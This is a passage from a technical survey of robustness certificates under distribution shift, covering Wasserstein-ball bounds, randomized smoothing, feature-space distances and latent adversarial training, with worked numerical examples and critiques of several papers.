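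The most robust of the ten networks classified 93.68% of the unaltered images correctly. The lowest accuracy found for it was 73.82% under W_∞, 42.57% under W_2 and 28.53% under W_1. An undefended network fell from 94.78% to zero under all three, so no certificate for it can improve on the trivial upper bound of 100% error. Under W_∞, where there is no shared budget, the new search has no advantage in finding lower accuracy. It reduced the first network's accuracy to 58.54% in four minutes, while AutoAttack, a standard collection of pointwise attacks, took 104 minutes to reach the 55.54% mentioned earlier.

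### Why the early certificates broke down

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, compared two upper bounds on the worst-case loss, the Lipschitz bound and the dual bound of Sinha and colleagues, on data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. They shifted every input by the same vector δ, which puts the new distribution at Wasserstein distance ‖δ‖ from the original for every order p.

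The Lipschitz bound requires a finite Lipschitz constant L, and the dual bound requires a finite smoothness constant K. Error rates have neither, so Weber and colleagues certified a smooth, bounded loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. They also kept the networks small and used exponential linear units for all activations.

Both bounds approached the ordinary loss as the shift went to zero. The dual bound quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. Both loosened as the networks became wider or deeper.

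The dual bound becomes vacuous at small radii when K is large. With squared distance as the transport cost, γ must exceed K/2, so the term γr² alone is at least Kr²/2. If the loss never exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous from r = √(2/K) onward, which is 0.14 for K = 100 and 0.014 for K = 10,000. The Lipschitz bound becomes vacuous by r = 1/L.

Depth makes the certificates looser still, because the bound on L that is easy to compute is the product of each layer's largest stretch. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each can stretch a vector by a factor of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together return every point to where it started. For ten such pairs, L is 1 and the product is about a million.

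Weber and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the distance. The Hellinger distance H is an f-divergence measure that runs from 0 to 1, with

H² = 1 − Σ √(p_i q_i)

for distributions on a list of values. Their ceiling on the worst-case loss in a Hellinger ball depends only on the maximum loss and on the mean and variance of the loss under P, so the size of the network has no direct effect. For a classifier with 5% error, the ceiling at Hellinger radius 0.1 is 12.9%, before any allowance for sampling error. This approach gave non-vacuous certificates for a large image classifier on ImageNet, whereas the largest dataset they list for the method of Sinha and colleagues is MNIST.

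The Hellinger bound can be very tight when the shift changes the proportions of a mixture. In one test, a digit's colour predicted its class in training, and the colours were reversed at test time. If a tenth of the digits have reversed colours, H is about 0.23. For a classifier with no training errors, the formula then gives a maximum test error of exactly 10%, which is the error of a classifier that relies on colour alone.

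Like the KL divergence, the Hellinger distance H gives only a trivial upper bound when two distributions share no values, because H then equals 1. The Gaussian test suits the Hellinger bound because Gaussians overlap everywhere, so H stays below 1 however far they move. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating H from real data is largely an open problem.

### The exact slope of a ReLU network

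Another way to tighten the Lipschitz bound is to find the true steepest slope. A ReLU network divides its input space into cells, one for each pattern of active and inactive units, and within a cell the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each cell D therefore has a fixed matrix of slopes, J_D. In the first version of their paper, Le and colleagues combine these matrices with the slope of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. For Euclidean distance, the result is

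L = √2 · (largest stretch of any J_D)

The factor √2 appears because cross-entropy changes by at most √2 per unit of change in the scores. This L replaces the product over layers, which would remove the factor of a million in the example of the ten pairs.

They also derive a lower bound, which shows when the certificate is exact. In a W_1 ball, the adversary can move a tiny amount of probability mass very far. If a wrong label's score rises relative to the right label's along some direction that never leaves its cell, the adversary's gain per unit of distance approaches the slope in that direction. If no slope anywhere is steeper, the lower bound equals the certificate's upper bound at every radius.

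The condition for an exact bound requires unbounded inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so an adversary cannot move an image indefinitely in one direction, and the upper bound remains valid for images but may not be exact. The number of cells is a bigger obstacle. Le and colleagues illustrate an exact bound with a network of two inputs and eight hidden units, where eight lines divide the plane into at most 37 cells. They say that scanning every cell is impractical for larger networks, and computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard in general.

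For smooth networks, the same version gives a lower bound based on the steepest slope anywhere, without requiring that slope to continue. This bound cannot hold in general, because a network whose scores always lie between −1 and 1 has a cross-entropy that cannot exceed a fixed value, while the lower bound grows in proportion to the radius without limit.

### Adding noise at inference

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certify accuracy directly, without needing the network's slope. Before classifying an input x, they replace it with a random draw from a smoothing distribution S(x), such as x plus Gaussian noise. The certificate applies to this randomized classifier, which needs only one draw per input.

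Let a(x, y) be the probability that the randomized classifier gives x its correct label y. Take two inputs x1 and x2 with the same label. After the noise, they produce two overlapping clouds of possible inputs, and whatever the classifier does, its accuracy on the two clouds can differ by no more than the total variation between them. Suppose this total variation is at most ψ(d) at distance d, where ψ is increasing and concave. Then for any Q in the W_1 ball of radius r, and a coupling of P and Q with mean distance at most r,

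|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| ≤ E[ψ(d(x1, x2))] ≤ ψ(E[d(x1, x2)]) ≤ ψ(r)

The second inequality is Jensen's: the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction,

ψ(r) = erf( r / (2√2·σ) )

where erf is the error function from the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, accuracy can fall by at most 8.0 points. Halving the noise nearly doubles the figure, to 15.9 points.

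The base model need not be Lipschitz, because the noise makes the randomized classifier smooth. The randomized classifier's accuracy changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of distance, even if the base classifier jumps abruptly between labels. The bound cannot be improved without more information about the model. For example, if all the data are at 0 and the base classifier is correct for inputs below r/2 and wrong above it, moving all the data to r lowers the randomized accuracy by exactly ψ(r).

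A larger σ also makes inputs harder to recognize, which lowers accuracy on unshifted data. Training the base model on noisy inputs recovers some of that accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues apply the method to colour changes that would be very large in pixel distance. One transformation multiplies the red, green and blue channels by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B and rescales the result. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest θ that turns one into the other, or infinite if no θ does. The method adds noise to θ rather than to the pixels, and it requires that applying two transformations in a row be equivalent to applying one with their parameters added together. The resulting ball contains only images with shifted colours, so the certificate does not cover blur.

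On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was often higher than an ordinary model's measured accuracy under such shifts. For small shifts it stayed fairly close to the accuracy of a model trained with noise, and for hue the two curves almost coincided. These are good results for a guarantee, but they do not measure tightness in the sense above. The measured curves come from random transformations and from models without noise at inference, so they are not lower bounds on the randomized classifier's worst case.

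The method also covers attacks that add small perturbations to the pixels, where the radius limits the average size of the perturbation. For these attacks, too, the certified accuracy was well above the undefended model's accuracy under attack.

### Concave certificates

Chu's concave certificate can be half the Lipschitz bound on the rise in the loss, as an example from Le and colleagues shows. The data consist of one point at x = 2, and the loss has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope 1/2 beyond 1. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the Lipschitz bound is r, while the concave certificate gives the true worst case, r/2.

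A concave certificate can give different bounds for activation functions that have the same Lipschitz constant. The ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) both have Lipschitz constant 1, but the output of tanh can never change by more than 2, however far its input moves. The certificate also does not require a differentiable loss or a bounded set of inputs.

Chu proves a lower bound to accompany the upper bound. The proof uses an adversary that divides the budget equally among the data points and moves a fraction of each point's mass to wherever the loss increases most per unit of transport cost. The upper bound assumes that every data point is as easy to attack as the easiest one.

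Suppose a classifier labels 100 points correctly, and the nearest misclassified input is 0.15 away for 50 of them and 0.6 away for the other 50. The two bounds and the true worst-case error rate under W_2 are as follows.

| Radius | Floor | True worst error | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23.6% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 0.15 | 53.1% | 53.1% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 100% |

At radius 0.1, the budget is too small to move all the easy points, so the ceiling is exact. At 0.15, the adversary has moved all the easy points, and each remaining point uses 16 times as much of the budget, but the ceiling is still calculated at the rate for easy points. The certificate is therefore tightest when the data points are about equally vulnerable, and a few images near a class boundary are enough to make it loose at larger radii.

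For deep networks, Chu replaces the exact curve with an "adversarial score", computed layer by layer using rules for composing and multiplying functions. The rules cover attention and layer normalization, which are standard in recent networks. In a regression experiment on real data, the score gave a tighter upper bound than the Lipschitz bound. Bai and colleagues use a gradient estimate, which can be lower still but is not an upper bound.

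### Verified slopes

Gokavarapu and colleagues take the slope from network verification software. A verifier is sound if it never returns a bound below the true maximum. Exact verifiers compute that maximum but can take exponential time, so scalable verifiers solve an easier problem whose feasible set contains the original feasible set.

For a ReLU unit, the easier problem replaces the bent line max(0, s) with a triangle. If the input s can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the relaxed output t may take any value that satisfies

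t ≥ 0, t ≥ s, t ≤ (s + 1)/2

At s = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation also allows every value up to 0.5. This excess can build up from layer to layer. The verifier may then fail to confirm that a safe network is safe, but it never confirms a false claim.

The theorem combines a verified Lipschitz constant L_f for the network, a Lipschitz constant L_ℓ for the loss as a function of the network's output, and a W_1 radius r on the inputs:

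worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + r·L_ℓ·L_f

The radius must come from a design requirement or from an estimate with a stated confidence level. The bound has the same form as the ordinary Lipschitz bound, so only the verifier can make it tighter.

The theorem also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The proof has a gap here because it compares the losses at two inputs using the first input's label probabilities for both, although the second input's may differ.

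The bound fails in a simple case. Let the true label be 0 for x below zero and 1 for x above zero, and let the model output 0 everywhere, with loss |output − label|. The model's slope is zero, so the theorem implies that the risk cannot increase. But if every input moves from −0.05 to 0.05, a distance of only 0.1, the risk rises from 0 to 1.

The Lipschitz argument holds if each point keeps its label when it moves, as most work on classifiers assumes. Otherwise, the bound needs an extra term. Adding r·κ is enough when the loss is between 0 and 1 and there are two labels whose probabilities change by at most κ per unit of distance. A verifier cannot compute κ from the network, because κ depends on how the labels are generated.

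### A tight bound on the wrong loss

Most of these certificates bound a continuous loss such as cross-entropy, while users mostly care about accuracy. In the revised version of their paper, Le and colleagues ask when the worst-case loss and the worst-case error rate rank models the same way. They call the continuous loss a surrogate loss because it stands in for the error count.

Their first theorem concerns transport that cannot change labels. It proves that the two orders agree for every empirical distribution, every positive radius and every pair of models exactly when the loss has the form

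loss = b_y + a·(1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right)

with a > 0. The offset b_y may depend on the true label y, but the scale a must be the same for all labels. The result holds for every order p from 1 to ∞.

One direction holds because the adversary cannot change labels, which makes the average of b_y the same for every distribution in the ball. The worst-case loss is therefore a constant plus *a* times the worst-case error rate, so both rank models in the same order.

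For the other direction, suppose the loss gives different values to two correct answers. One model can then be correct everywhere but always have the higher loss, while another has the lower loss except on a small share of the data, where it is wrong. If that share is small enough, the second model has the lower average loss despite its higher error rate. Similar constructions rule out losses that differ between wrong answers or whose scale varies with the label. To extend the argument to Wasserstein balls, Le and colleagues place the data points far apart and keep the scores constant around each one, so an adversary with the given budget can change almost nothing.

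Their second theorem shows that a model with a lower worst-case loss can have a much higher worst-case error rate. The result covers cross-entropy, hinge loss and several other common losses. For any radius, there are a data distribution and two models, one with a worst-case error rate of zero and the other with a rate as close to 100% as desired, such that the second model has the lower worst-case loss.

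A case with one data point shows how this happens. Put the point at x = 0 and let the ball be W_2 with radius 0.1. Model A gives the right label a probability of 0.999 near the point, but only 0.49 from distance 0.1054 onward, where it is narrowly wrong. Model B gives the right label a probability of 0.51 everywhere. The adversary's budget is 0.1² = 0.01, and reaching A's errors costs 0.1054² ≈ 0.0111 per unit of mass, so the adversary can move 90% of the mass there. A's worst-case cross-entropy is then

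0.1·(−log 0.999) + 0.9·(−log 0.49) ≈ 0.642

B's cross-entropy is −log 0.51 ≈ 0.673 wherever the mass goes.

| Model | Worst-case error rate | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.642 |
| B | 0% | 0.673 |

Model A has a lower worst-case loss than model B, even though the adversary can make A wrong nine times in ten and B is never wrong. Choosing the model with the lower worst-case loss therefore selects A. Both losses are exact, so a tighter certificate would not change this choice.

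An upper bound on average cross-entropy still implies an upper bound on the error rate. Every wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.693. This gives a bound of 92.6% for A, close to its true error rate of 90%, and 97.1% for B, whose true error rate is zero.

The theorems show that such cases exist but not how common they are among trained networks. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others and found a disagreement on the ordinary test set, where one of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the reference network for all three orders tested. Because these figures come from attacks, they give only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and the networks could rank differently under the true worst cases. Le and colleagues also produced disagreements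 on purpose by centring the ball on a single selected image. They recommend using a surrogate loss to search for damaging inputs, then counting errors to choose how much mass to move.

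## Measuring the ball in a learned feature space

Colouring a grey digit red changes most of its pixels but not which digit it is. If the ground cost counts pixels, this is a long move, and a ball small enough to keep out meaningless images also keeps out the red digit. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, therefore measure the move between features. Let g(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer. Their ground cost is

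c_θ((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² if y = y′, and ∞ if y ≠ y′

The cost has a subscript because it depends on the network's own weights. Apart from the factor ½, it is the squared W_2 cost on features, so a budget ρ corresponds to a latent radius of √(2ρ). Two inputs with the same label and the same features are at distance zero. Swapping them uses none of the adversary's budget but gains it nothing, since the classifier takes only g(x) as input.

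The argument for this cost is based on earlier findings that distances between the features of high-capacity networks tend to follow differences in meaning, which is why Volpi and colleagues call the feature space a semantic space. It is less clear how well this finding applies to a small network, such as the one in their digit experiment.

Their algorithm uses the robust surrogate with this new cost and a fixed price γ:

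1. Train the network on the current data set with ordinary gradient steps (100 in the digit experiment).
2. Draw images from the data set. For each image x0, climb ℓ(θ; x) − γc_θ(x, x0) by gradient steps on the pixels (15 in the digit experiment), keeping the label.
3. Add the new images to the data set and return to step 1. After the last round, train on everything.

The original images stay in the data set, and later rounds can start from images generated in earlier ones. An image can therefore move further over several rounds than the penalty would allow in a single round.

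For large γ, the surrogate has a simple approximation. Write v = g(x) for the feature, w_j for the classifier's weight vector for class j, and p_j for the probability the network gives that class. Then

surrogate ≈ ℓ + (1/2γ)·‖w_y − Σ p_j w_j‖²

The extra term pulls the average weight vector towards that of the correct class y, whereas ridge regularization pulls all weights towards zero. The paper's theorem has 1/γ where its proof gives 1/(2γ). The upper bound still holds despite this error, but the lower bound is too high for large γ.

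### Digits from other sources

Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four datasets not used in training: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from US mail). They tried eleven values of γ, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴. After two rounds, their method beat ordinary training on the first three datasets and did worse on USPS at every value of γ. Qiao, Zhao and Peng reran the method in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) and found larger gains.

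| Test set | Ordinary training | Two rounds, lowest to highest over γ | Rerun: ordinary training | Rerun: Volpi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 29.9–32.7% | 27.8% | 35.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 56.1–58.9% | 52.7% | 60.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 42.3–44.5% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 76.0–78.8% | 76.9% | 77.3% |

Volpi and colleagues attribute the loss on USPS to that dataset's similarity to MNIST, arguing that a search for hard cases does not explore the region so close to the training data. The effect may not be real, because the loss is at most three points, results varied by one to two points between runs, and there was no loss in the rerun.

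γ matters surprisingly little. Multiplying the penalty on movement by ten billion should keep the images from moving, yet SVHN accuracy varies by no more than three points. Perhaps the limit of 15 steps restricts the images more than the penalty does. With a step size of 1, a very steep penalty may also make the gradient ascent overshoot instead of keeping the image near its start. Either way, the experiment is better evidence for adding hard images than for any particular radius.

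Volpi and colleagues also compared the feature-space penalty with a pixel-space penalty, using one round and γ = 10⁴ for both, and found that the feature-space version did better on unseen sets. An ablation by Qiao and colleagues suggests a smaller role for the feature distance. They argue that it keeps the new images too close to the old ones, so they push images away from the training data by adding a reward for those that an autoencoder trained on the original data reconstructs badly. Their full method averaged 59.5% over the four test sets. The average fell to 55.4% without the reward and to 58.7% without the feature penalty.

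A second experiment by Volpi and colleagues, on labelling the parts of synthetic street scenes, gave mixed results. They scored each model by the overlap between predicted and true regions. The score rose from 10.9 to 22.0 for a model trained on motorway scenes at night and tested on a New York-like city in winter, but it fell in nine of ten test conditions for a model trained on the New York-like city in spring.

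### The scale of the features

Suppose we multiply every feature by 10 and divide the classifier's weights by 10. The network gives the same output for every input, but all distances in feature space are now ten times as large, so a fixed radius allows a tenth as much movement as before.

In the earlier example with a worst-case loss of 1.44, we can treat z as a feature and 2 as the classifier's weight. If we multiply the features by 10, the weight becomes 0.2 and the worst case at radius 0.1 is (1 + 0.2·0.1)² = 1.0404. If we divide them by 10 instead, the weight becomes 20 and the worst case is (1 + 20·0.1)² = 9. All three versions compute the same function, so we can't interpret a latent radius without knowing the scale of the features.

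A fixed penalty weight γ has the same defect, because multiplying the features by 10 multiplies the squared distances by 100, which has the same effect as multiplying γ by 100. This weakens the comparison between the pixel and feature penalties. Both used γ = 10⁴, but squared pixel distances and squared feature distances are in different units, so one penalty may have been stricter. A fairer test would tune γ separately for each.

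One fix is to state the radius as a fraction of the typical feature size. In the example, the features have a root-mean-square of 0.5, so a radius of 0.1 is 20% of that. After the rescaling, 20% is a radius of 1, and the worst case is again (1 + 0.2·1)² = 1.44. Scaling every feature vector to unit length also removes the overall scale.

Neither repair helps if we stretch one coordinate of the features and leave the others alone, a change that the classifier's weights can also undo. The Mahalanobis distance handles this case. Its square is

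(v − v′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − v′)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If an invertible matrix A transforms the features, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the two changes cancel.

### Features that no input produces

The theorems of Volpi and colleagues assume that every vector in the feature space is the feature of some input. No continuous image encoder satisfies this assumption, because pixel values are bounded, so the features are bounded too.

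For example, suppose the input is a number x, the feature map is g(x) = (x, x), and the classifier computes v1 − v2 from the features (v1, v2). The network outputs 0 for every input, so no change to the data can affect the output. A latent adversary with radius 0.1 can still raise v1 and lower v2 by 0.07 each, which moves the output to 0.14. It can do this because it may move features off the line v1 = v2, where the features of every input lie.

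Including unreachable points doesn't invalidate a certificate, because they only enlarge the set of distributions, so the worst case over the latent ball is at least as bad as the worst case over its reachable part. But the bound may be very loose, and training against the whole latent ball may reduce accuracy to guard against features that cannot occur. The augmentation algorithm avoids this problem by running gradient ascent on pixels, so every feature it visits comes from an actual array of pixels.

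An array of pixels can be meaningless, so Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, look for realistic cases by placing the ball in the latent space of an autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an input to a short vector and a decoder that rebuilds the input from it. Here the inputs are environments for training robots, such as a background image or an object to grasp. They put a W_1 ball around the encoded training environments, use gradient ascent to move points in the latent space toward higher loss, and decode the results into new images or objects for training. The decoder can turn any latent vector into an image or object, but encoding that output again may give a different vector. The distance the adversary moved a point can therefore differ from the distance between the encoded objects.

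They also want distances between latent vectors to reflect differences in how difficult the environments are for the robot. They train a small network to predict the robot's cost from the latent vector, and they hold an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant near a fixed value. Environments with very different predicted costs must then lie far apart. Lengthening all the latent vectors would satisfy this constraint trivially, so they penalize the vectors' length, which also limits the rescaling trick.

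In one task, a pendulum with a camera on it had to swing up using a landmark in the background. With landmarks closer to the centre than in training, the average reward was 0.432, compared with 0.359 without any augmentation. The reward on the training scenes fell from 0.892 to 0.858. In a related task with handwritten digits as the background, removing the Lipschitz constraint lowered the reward for all seven digits tested.

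The results on a real robot arm were stronger. Three policies picked up 95% to 97.5% of 40 common objects, compared with 82.5% to 85% without augmentation and 90% after training on randomly assembled shapes. Ren and Majumdar's theoretical bound covers only the predicted cost, because the simulator that gives the true cost is not differentiable, so they replaced it with the predictor.

### A distance that changes during training

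Because c_θ depends on the encoder's weights, each training step changes the ball as well as the model. A distribution can be inside the ball at one step and outside it at the next, so the radius used during training doesn't define a fixed set of distributions. A radius reported for the finished model therefore has to be measured with the finished encoder.

The moving distance also changes the gradient. If x* is the input that attains the surrogate's maximum, then

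gradient of the surrogate = ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x*) − γ·∇_θ c_θ(x*, x0)

Volpi and colleagues give only the first term. That is correct for the classifier's weights, which do not appear in c_θ, but not for the encoder's. Omitting the second term may help. Gradient descent with it would push g(x*) and g(x0) apart, and an easy way to do that is to enlarge all the features, which lowers the objective without making the network more robust. But without the second term, the algorithm no longer descends the objective it is meant to minimize.

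Freezing the encoder before defining the ball keeps the ball from changing during training. Ren and Majumdar instead retrain the autoencoder in every round and encode all the environments again. Their distances always reflect the latest autoencoder, but the ball changes from round to round.

A third option takes the representation from outside. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, first proposed in a 2025 conference version, keep the ball on the inputs and add a charge for changing a fixed linear representation. Its directions t_1, …, t_m might be the coefficients of regressions on related data sets. With Euclidean distance, the cost of moving x to x′ with the label unchanged is

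‖x − x′‖² + Σ λ_j (t_jᵀ(x − x′))²

A large λ_j makes it expensive to change the representation along t_j, and an infinite λ_j forbids it. For linear regression with coefficients β and squared error, they derive an exact formula for the worst case:

worst-case error = (√MSE + √ρ·q(β))²

Here MSE is the ordinary mean squared error, and q(β)² is the minimum of ‖β − Σ κ_j t_j‖² + Σ κ_j²/λ_j over numbers κ_1, …, κ_m. The penalty q is small when β is close to a combination of the representation's directions.

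With two covariates, the first of which is the representation, the formula becomes q(β)² = β1²/(1 + λ) + β2². If MSE = 1 and √ρ = 0.1, a model with β = (2, 0) has a worst-case error of 1.44 at λ = 0, 1.21 at λ = 3, and 1 when λ is infinite. For a model with β = (0, 2), the error stays at 1.44 for every λ, so training favours models that rely on the representation.

This cost function adds a term for changes in the representation to the ordinary input distance, so input changes that the features ignore still have a cost, whereas in Volpi and colleagues' work they have none. Because the ball is defined on the inputs and the representation is fixed, every perturbed feature vector comes from an actual input, and the distance doesn't change during training. The scale of the representation still matters, because doubling t_j has the same effect as quadrupling λ_j, but Wang and colleagues choose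 λ by cross-validation, which can compensate for differences in scale.

The extra transport cost makes sense only if the representation is stable across populations. If a hospital's new scanner shifts the data in exactly the directions that carry this extra cost, the method has shrunk the ball where the hospital most needed protection. The rule for the radius is sensible for estimating a linear model, but it doesn't account for how far next year's data will move. It uses the smallest budget for which, with a set probability such as 95%, the true best coefficients are optimal for at least one distribution in the ball. This budget shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows.

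### From an input ball to a latent ball

A Lipschitz encoder gives a way to pass from inputs to features. Suppose ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L·d(x, x′) for all inputs. Take any distribution Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε and any coupling π of P and Q. If we draw a pair (x, x′) from π and apply g to both, we get a coupling of the feature distributions g_#P and g_#Q, and

(E_π‖g(x) − g(x′)‖^p)^(1/p) ≤ L·(E_π[d(x, x′)^p])^(1/p)

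The best choice of π brings the right side down to L·W_p(P, Q), so

W_p(g_#P, g_#Q) ≤ L·ε

The encoder therefore sends the input ball of radius ε into the latent ball of radius Lε. Labels come along unchanged, and for a classifier h on top of g we have

worst-case risk of h∘g at input radius ε ≤ worst-case risk of h at latent radius Lε

This bound is useful because h is often a single linear layer, for which the right side may be easy to compute. It also solves the problem of scale. Suppose L = 1 and ε = 0.1 in the example with a worst-case loss of 1.44. Multiplying the features by 10 raises L to 10 and the latent radius to 1, but the bound is still (1 + 0.2·1)² = 1.44. The bound's weakness is L, because easily computed Lipschitz constants for deep networks can be far too large.

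The converse, that robustness on the input ball implies robustness on the latent ball, is false. The latent ball may contain features that no input produces, as with g(x) = (x, x), whose output always has two equal halves. It may also contain features of inputs that are far from the original ones. For example, an encoder that ignores colour gives a grey digit and a red copy of it the same features, however large the pixel distance between them.

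A converse also needs a lower bound, ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ a·d(x, x′) with a > 0. Then any input distribution whose feature distribution is within Wasserstein distance s of the original feature distribution is within s/a of P. No such a exists for an encoder that discards information, and encoders are often used to discard information such as colour.

### Perturbing a language model's hidden states

Researchers also perturb the internal features of language models, usually without mentioning Wasserstein balls. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) describes latent adversarial training, in which an adversary adds a vector δ(x) to the model's hidden state after some layer. The adversary chooses δ(x) separately for each prompt x to make the model's answer worse, subject to ‖δ(x)‖ ≤ ε. The model then trains with the perturbation in place.

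Each prompt has its own perturbation limit, so this is the W_∞ problem with the ball centered on the distribution of hidden states. Under W_2, the adversary could instead concentrate a shared budget on a few prompts. Training against the separate limits covers small disturbances to every prompt, but not drastic changes to a few, such as when a few users write in an unfamiliar dialect.

Fu and Barez want models to answer equally well however a user phrases a question. Their adversary makes the perturbation δ(x) as long as possible while keeping the change in the model's loss below a threshold, because a paraphrase should barely change how well the model predicts the right answer. Since the limit is on the loss, multiplying the hidden states by 10 multiplies the best δ(x) by 10 and leaves the problem the same. But the adversary does not maximize the loss within a given distance, as is usual,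 so its result is not a worst-case risk. There may also be no sentence that produces the perturbed hidden state.

The motivation came from a test of Llama-2-13b-chat on 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. Answer quality tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase's hidden state was further from the original question's, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The link is real but modest, so many distant paraphrases may do no harm.

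Training with the new adversary raised the win rate on the worst paraphrase by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The test used written paraphrases, so the gain applies to prompts that people could type. With only 100 questions, a gain at the low end of that range is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Certificates stated on features

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, certify a simple classifier on features and use the Lipschitz link to carry the result back to the inputs. They fit a Gaussian to each class's features, with mean μ_i, covariance Σ_i and class frequency w_i, and choose the class with the highest score:

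score_i(v) = −(v − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (v − μ_i) − log det Σ_i + 2 log w_i

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean. Suppose all classes have the same covariance Σ. Let m be the gap between the two highest scores, and let c be the largest value of ‖Σ⁻¹(μ_i − μ_k)‖ between the predicted class k and any other class i. The predicted class cannot change while the feature moves by less than m/(2c). The formula for unequal covariances is longer.

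For example, suppose two equally common classes have one-dimensional features with means −2 and 2 and variance 1. A feature at 1 has squared distances of 9 and 1 to the two means, and the other terms of the score are the same for both classes, so m = 8. With c = 4, the certified radius is 1, which equals the distance to the boundary at 0. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant 10 near the input, the certified radius in input space is 0.1.

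The guarantee depends on the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate with CLEVER, a method that samples slopes near the input and extrapolates to the steepest. The estimate can fall below the true value, which makes the certified radius too large. On CIFAR-10 they report a certified accuracy of 78.2% at Euclidean radius 0.5, against 60.2% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Without a proved upper bound on the slope, the 78.2% is an estimate of certified accuracy, and part of the lead may come from using an estimated constant.

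The paper also proves a theorem for features that are only roughly Gaussian. If the KL divergence of the real feature distribution from the fitted mixture is at most κ, certified accuracy on the real features is at least its value under the mixture minus √(κ/2). A κ of 0.02 therefore lowers the bound by 10 percentage points, and a κ of 2 makes it vacuous. The proof counts the features at which the classifier's prediction is certified not to change, whether or not that prediction is correct, so it bounds stability more than accuracy.

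As evidence that the features are Gaussian, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passed a standard normality test, but passing the test does not bound the divergence. The radius m/(2c) follows from algebra alone and holds for any data, so a user with a labelled test set and a proved Lipschitz constant can compute certified accuracy on that set without assuming the features are Gaussian.

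Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, do without the encoder's slope by adding noise to the input. Their method extends randomized smoothing, an established way to certify classifiers, to feature vectors. They scale features to unit length and average g(x + noise) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Call the result ĝ(x). They then measure how well the features withstand the noise:

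S(x) = ½·(1 + mean cosine similarity between g(x + noise) and g(x))

For any altered input x′ within Euclidean distance ε of x, the certificate is

cos(ĝ(x′), g(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and Φ⁻¹(S(x)) must exceed ε/σ.

The proof uses the fact that, for any function with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of its average over Gaussian noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Here the function is the cosine similarity to g(x), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its average at x is S(x). Its average at x′ is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ). Undoing the rescaling gives a lower bound on the inner product of ĝ(x′) and g(x). Because ĝ(x′) is an average of unit vectors, its length is at most 1, so dividing by that length to get a cosine cannot lower a positive bound.

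If the mean cosine under noise is 0.9, then S = 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the similarity stays above about 0.75 for changes of up to 0.25, and above 0.5 for changes of up to 0.485. Unit vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 are at most 1 apart. The certificate therefore guarantees that a ball of inputs maps into a ball of features, as the Lipschitz link does, but with a radius computed separately for each image.

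Ordinary encoders do not withstand noise well. For CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images and captions, the average radius within which the similarity stayed above 0.5 was 0.101 at σ = 0.5. Xia and colleagues raised this radius to 0.455 by putting a trained denoiser before the frozen encoder and a small correcting network after it.

How useful a feature certificate is depends on the task that uses the features. When Xia and colleagues trained a classifier on top of the improved CLIP encoder, 72.6% of images from 50 ImageNet classes had a certified correct label at radius 0.5, close to the 73.3% from smoothing the classifier directly. Matching photographs to captions was much harder. At σ = 0.25, the encoder's match was correct and certified for 45.2% of photographs at radius 0, but for only 10.8% at radius 0.25. Many captions describe similar scenes and lie close together in the feature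 space, so a small shift can change the best match.

No certificate covers the full systems that feed these features to a language model, so Xia and colleagues tested those systems with attacks instead. One attack cut the captioning accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 92% to 1%. With the smoothed encoder, accuracy under the attack was 63%. The attack could change every pixel by up to 16/255, which on a 224 by 224 colour image can amount to a Euclidean distance of about 24. That is about fifty times the average certified radius, so the improvement is an experimental result that the guarantee does not cover.

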